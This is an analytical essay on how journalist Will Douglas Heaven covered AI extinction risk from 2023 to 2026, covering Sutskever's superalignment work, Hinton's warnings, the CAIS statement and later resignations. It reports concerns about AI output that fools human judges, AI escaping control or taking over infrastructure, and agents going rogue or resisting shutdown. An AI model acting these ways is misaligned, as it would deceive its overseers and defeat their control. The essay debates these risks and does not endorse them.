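Ilya Sutskever studied under Hinton. In 2012 they and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier software. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. When Heaven met him there in 2023 for an interview published on 26 October, his priority had shifted from building the company's next model to working out how to stop a superintelligence from going rogue. He thought superintelligence might arrive within ten years.

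OpenAI had announced a team for this in July, led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike. They called the work "superalignment", meaning alignment for superintelligence, and warned that the technology could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" (Mollman 2023, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*). OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power and set a four-year deadline.

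Leike gave Heaven the clearest reason for the project. Existing methods depend on people being able to judge reliably what an AI system is doing. People can tell whether a short summary is accurate, but they may miss a flaw in a design too complicated for any human engineer to follow. Training that rewards work for looking right could then reward work that only fools the judges, and the problem would grow as the systems improved.

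The team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). An obvious objection is that people would first have to know the AI was trustworthy. Heaven's article explains why the problem is hard but omits the plan, so readers have little chance to judge OpenAI's solution.

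They get Sutskever's ideal instead, an AI that feels about people as parents feel about their children. He explained the idea more fully in TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*. Parents look after the interests of a baby much less intelligent than they are, he argued, so "we know that it's possible" for a weaker being to have a stronger one on its side. The example doesn't show how to put such care into a machine, and in human parents it has a long evolutionary history. Hinton later took up a similar idea, the "maternal instincts" in the title of his interview with Zhao.

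For the other side, Heaven quotes social media posts by three critics of the industry, Abeba Birhane, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a translated reprint of the interview, Birhane mocked OpenAI's announcement as grand but empty, and Mitchell joked that her alignment was bigger than OpenAI's. The quotes convey the critics' scorn without explaining what they thought was wrong with the project.

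Heaven also asked Sutskever about his February 2022 post suggesting that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Sutskever laughed, but he hadn't been joking. He compared language models to Boltzmann brains, which in a thought experiment form by chance from random movements of matter and soon disappear. Likewise, when someone finishes talking to a model, whatever was there is gone. The comparison describes how briefly a model's mind might last if it had one, but gives no reason to think it does. Sutskever claimed only that the possibility was hard to argue against.

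At the end of the interview, Sutskever discussed what might happen after people solved the problem of rogue AI. "Many people will choose to become part AI," he said, starting with "the most daring, adventurous people". Heaven asked if he would do it, and he said maybe.

Heaven presents this as a surprise, but Sutskever had raised the idea before. In the transcript *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he says that even if AI were safe and nobody misused it, natural selection among ideas and organisations would continue, and people who stayed as they were might not keep their place. He gives joining with AI as one possible response.

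Heaven kept more distance from Sutskever than he had from Hinton. In the opening of the interview, quoted in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* (2023), Heaven calls much of what Sutskever says "wild", though "not nearly as wild" as it would have sounded a year or two before. He says Sutskever sees superintelligence coming "with the foresight of a true believer", and adds that when a technology doesn't exist, "you can say whatever you want about it".

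That last remark is Heaven's best objection, and it applies as much to Sutskever's hopes of curing diseases and solving global warming as to his fears. Heaven returned to Sutskever in his 2025 essay on AGI, which is mainly about belief. Sutskever seems to have been sincere. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) reported in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that he had planned a shelter for the day machines became smarter than people.

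On 17 November 2023, three weeks after the interview came out, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever rarely spoke to the press, so Heaven's article was one of the few recent accounts of his thinking. Mollman used it the next day to explain who Sutskever was and why he was worried. Anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about safety and how fast to sell new products.

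The interview fitted that explanation but was weak evidence for it. Sutskever didn't criticise Altman in it, and the board said in its statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid", which is a complaint about honesty. The removal failed. Sutskever apologised, left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, as GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* reported. Hinton said in 2024 that he supported the firing on safety grounds, according to *Ilya Sutskever* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

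### How Heaven interviews

Heaven lets his sources finish an argument. Hinton explains his views on learning, communication and subgoals before LeCun disagrees, and Heaven saves his own doubts for the last few lines. This lets newcomers follow the case for alarm in its strongest form, but some weak claims go unchallenged, including Hinton's calculation about the brain's connections.

Heaven's objections are most useful when they are specific. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told him that Sutskever had once driven from Toronto to New York and filled the trunk of his car with scarce graphics chips. Sutskever said he had bought his first ones online. Heaven printed both versions and called the tale great but added that it "just might not be true". AIPressRoom's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* reproduces this part of the article. Heaven was less exact about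 the larger claims, where he used "wild" and "true believer", which influence how readers feel about Sutskever's views before they have heard the reasons for them.

Both interviews are in the first person. Heaven sits at Hinton's kitchen table, turning his head to follow Hinton, who paces for an hour because he has a bad back. The first person lets readers tell which opinions are Heaven's and see that he met the man he is describing. It also adds drama unrelated to the argument. For example, the day has turned grey and wet as Heaven leaves, and Hinton tells him to enjoy himself because he may not have long left, then chuckles and shuts the door.

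The setting can also make a practised remark seem spontaneous. Hinton told Heaven that it was sometimes "as if aliens had landed" and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. That week he said almost the same words to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, adding that he had been unable to sleep for months.

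## How his treatment of extinction risk changed, 2023 to 2026

At the end of May 2023, four weeks after Heaven's interview with Geoffrey Hinton appeared, Hinton signed a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. It called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. Two weeks later, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven asked whether AI had really become more dangerous and why the people who had built it were now warning about it.

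Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, told Heaven that the organisers chose "extinction" because "existential risk" can "mean a lot of things to a lot of different people", and they wanted to make clear that they didn't mean a damaged economy. They kept the statement short partly because the signatories, according to Columbia Journalism Review, didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks also said that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message".

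A signature therefore revealed little about the signer's views. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign, and signing did not commit them to a law, a pause or a change in their own company's plans.

### Why the fear spread

Low (2023) reprinted Heaven's explanation on a blog, in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. The explanation is mostly about psychology and motives. ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said people saw the sudden jump in abilities "as a harbinger of more future jumps". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, thought that talking to a chatbot made it seem humanlike, which made other claims about it easier to believe.

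Heaven also pointed out that warnings of doom had followed AI hype before. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings after neural networks had their first big successes, in 2012 and 2015. Unlike them, many of the people giving warnings in 2023 were AI experts.

The motives he reported were commercial. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed people to take a position. A company can agree that a future superintelligence would be dangerous without accepting limits on what it sells today. Chollet said that if a company wants people to think its work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it".

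Whittaker was the most dismissive. She said there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI posed an existential risk, and that "ghost stories are contagious". In a summary of the article, OODA Loop wrote that the ghost-story remark "sums it up nicely".

Heaven set out the argument behind the fear, taking it from a paper by Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had signed the statement. Its three premises are that people could build a superintelligence, that they might be unable to control it, and that it might do things they don't want. Heaven concluded from these that people could build a machine and be unable to stop it from doing things they don't want, "up to and including wiping us out".

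Each premise is only a possibility, which makes the argument hard to deny but limits what it proves. Suppose someone gives each premise a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But a machine could do many unwanted things without killing anyone, so an estimate of extinction also needs the chance that the unwanted thing kills everybody, which the premises don't provide. Vold herself wrote that such arguments "must be theoretical in nature", because nothing like this has happened before.

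Some of the dangers in the article don't require a superintelligence. Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, AI researchers at Berkeley, had listed risks including a chatbot that tells millions of people to drop out of college and superweapons that states build with AI. Hendrycks thought a broken AI system could be disastrous without being all-powerful.

Heaven called these futures "a string of what-ifs" and asked why people believed in them, but he didn't try to work out which were likely. Explaining why a fear spreads can't show that it is mistaken, and his 2025 essay comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory has the same gap. Most of the people who explain the fear in the 2023 article don't share it.

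Heaven did not challenge Whittaker's remark about 1950, although his own article contained evidence against it. Hendrycks had studied how neural networks can behave in undesirable ways when given unfamiliar inputs, which nobody could have done in 1950. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI lab, had said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told Heaven that the pace of progress had "led scientists to rethink the risks". Ng still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, a view close to Heaven's.

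### September 2026

Public interest in extinction risk faded after 2023. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, "and then: we moved on".

Heaven's public work in early summer 2026 fits that description. On 1 June he had a 25-minute slot at SXSW London. The festival's listing, *Five Things You Need to Know About AI* (2026), advertised a tour of the five most important concepts in AI, from agents in the workplace to whatever comes after language models, and didn't mention extinction.

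Three months later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Axios reported that his post had over 110 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger's concern was about future systems, and Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026) quotes him as worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

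MIT Technology Review held its subscriber event a week after the resignation and published the written answers on 18 September. It introduced the answers by describing the event's subject as the question on everyone's lips. The magazine was following the public debate, and there is no sign that Heaven had started it.

A reader first asked whether they were going to die. Grace Huckins replied that everyone does eventually, and that AI could well be the cause. AI-equipped drones were already killing people in Ukraine, and Huckins expected cyberattacks on hospitals to kill people soon. Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, but noted that the doomers' forecasts about AI's abilities and about alignment had proved uncomfortably accurate. Huckins wrote that this didn't mean their worst predictions would come true, but that it was reason enough to take them seriously.

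The second answer is almost certainly Heaven's, because he and Huckins were the only two people answering. He put the chance that AI would kill the reader above zero. An attack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents no longer seemed as far-fetched to him as it once had. He thought it was possible but unlikely that a pathogen designed by AI would spread, or that the world economy would collapse and cause conflict and famine. He rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone, which he associated with apocalyptic science fiction.

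The harms Heaven considers plausible have become much more severe. After interviewing Hinton in 2023, he named lost jobs, inequality, sexism and racism. By 2026 his list included events that could kill large numbers of people. His infrastructure scenario resembles a warning Dario Amodei gave that month. In Franzen's summary, Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

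Heaven also gave more space to the question of whether AI would cause human extinction. In June 2023 he mainly asked why other people were talking about it, whereas in 2026 he had to say whether he expected it. His rejection of the idea didn't soften. In 2023 he wrote that he couldn't "make the jump" to robot overlords, and in 2026 he answered with a plain no.

He has also come closer to saying which step of the argument he rejects. In a review of the assumptions behind predictions of existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe the central fear as power-seeking AI that takes control of critical infrastructure, "or even humanity as a whole". Heaven now takes an attack on infrastructure seriously, but he doesn't believe such a disaster would reach everyone.

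Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* makes a good case for that view, arguing that "a little math" shows extinction wouldn't be easy to cause. A pathogen that killed 99.9% of about 8 billion people would still leave about 8 million alive. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to reach even remote islands and research stations, or leave the survivors unable to recover. The obvious reply is that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, could look for survivors.

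Heaven also answered "no" to a narrower question than the one that worries some researchers. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die". Heaven and Christiano could both be right, because an existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone.

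### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's planned public offering, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

Coxon had already denied this in a post quoted by AfroTech, writing "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Marketing is a poor explanation for a warning from someone who has just resigned, though it could still explain why a company tolerates such warnings from its staff.

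David Krueger, the researcher who told Heaven that he had AGI backwards, called the publicity-stunt theory "demonstrably false" before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. He argued that the concerns go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, but accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The companies could still find the idea useful even though they didn't invent it.

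Heaven's 2023 article contains better evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called the doomers' view "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time". Both worked for companies that build language models, so if fear sells AI, they had much the same reason as Altman to spread it.

Burrell's theory about regulation is easier to test. If talk of extinction protects AI companies' current business, it shouldn't lead to rules that threaten their plans. But by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, which several leading companies are trying to build. The warnings may have been an easy way to look responsible in 2023, but by 2026 they carried a commercial risk.

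### Whether they crowd out present harms

Burrell also told Heaven that talk of extinction was "a way to skim over everything that's happening in the present day". Heaven made a similar point himself, writing that budgets and attention are limited, so people may overlook harms less extreme than nuclear war. That is plausible, but he didn't name a law, a budget or an investigation that had lost out.

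Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have distracted the American public from other concerns about AI. Axios reported that people were growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues more specifically that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged armies and health services to use it before it is ready. People who don't know the technology well are then more likely to accept its mistakes. An army could trust AI too much after hearing a salesman praise it or a doomer say it would soon be unstoppable, so this criticism applies to both.

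Franzen worries less about extinction than about people who use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". His concern need not compete with the doomers'. A hospital that protects itself against AI-assisted cyberattacks is safer whatever its managers think about superintelligence. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and someone who rejects AI doom can still want AI safety.

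### Whether recent AI behaviour is evidence

By October 2026 the argument also covered incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, asked Kaplan what those incidents did and didn't show. Kaplan still thought the doomers were wrong, and said where he thought the real risks lay.

Such an incident supports Vold's third premise, that AI may do things people don't want, and makes Heaven's infrastructure scenario easier to believe. It is much weaker evidence that AI will seek power or resist control, since an agent can go wrong because it misread its task or because someone gave it too much access. Supporting the stronger claim would require cases in which an agent tries, without being asked, to gain control or to stop people from switching it off.

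Direct evidence of human extinction would come too late, so a more useful test is whether the earlier steps in the argument are coming true. Huckins applied roughly this test by looking at the doomers' record, but didn't say in that answer which forecasts had been accurate. A fair check would list the accurate forecasts and count the failures too.

### Critics of the press

Some critics think journalists have been too credulous about AI doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes much of the idea's promotion to two overlapping movements, "rationality", whose members try to reason more accurately, and effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The writer found that reporters rarely mentioned the movements' biggest funders, the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted former billionaire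 Sam Bankman-Fried. He or she holds the three responsible for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

Heaven's 2023 article is partly open to this criticism. He introduced CAIS as "an agenda-pushing research organization" without saying there what its agenda was or who funded the organization. Later that year he told readers more about Mustafa Suleyman's commercial interests, and they need to know about donors' interests too.

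The broader charge that he is credulous doesn't fit that article, which mostly quotes sceptics. It is fairer when applied to his interviews with Hinton and Sutskever, in which he left some weak claims unchallenged.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained instead that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the danger. The CAIS statement also left this out, and Heaven's 2023 article did little to supply it. A warning can be correct without offering a remedy, but readers can't do much with such a warning.

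The magazine had published a more sympathetic account of the doomers in December 2025, the same month as Heaven's own essay on AI hype. It invited the journalist Garrison Lovely to contribute to a set of stories called "Hype Correction". In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Lovely explains that the piece began as a feature and became a collection of interviews. Lovely asked Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, why they were still worried. In 2023, Heaven had relied mainly on sceptics to explain the fear, whereas Lovely let the worried people explain it themselves.
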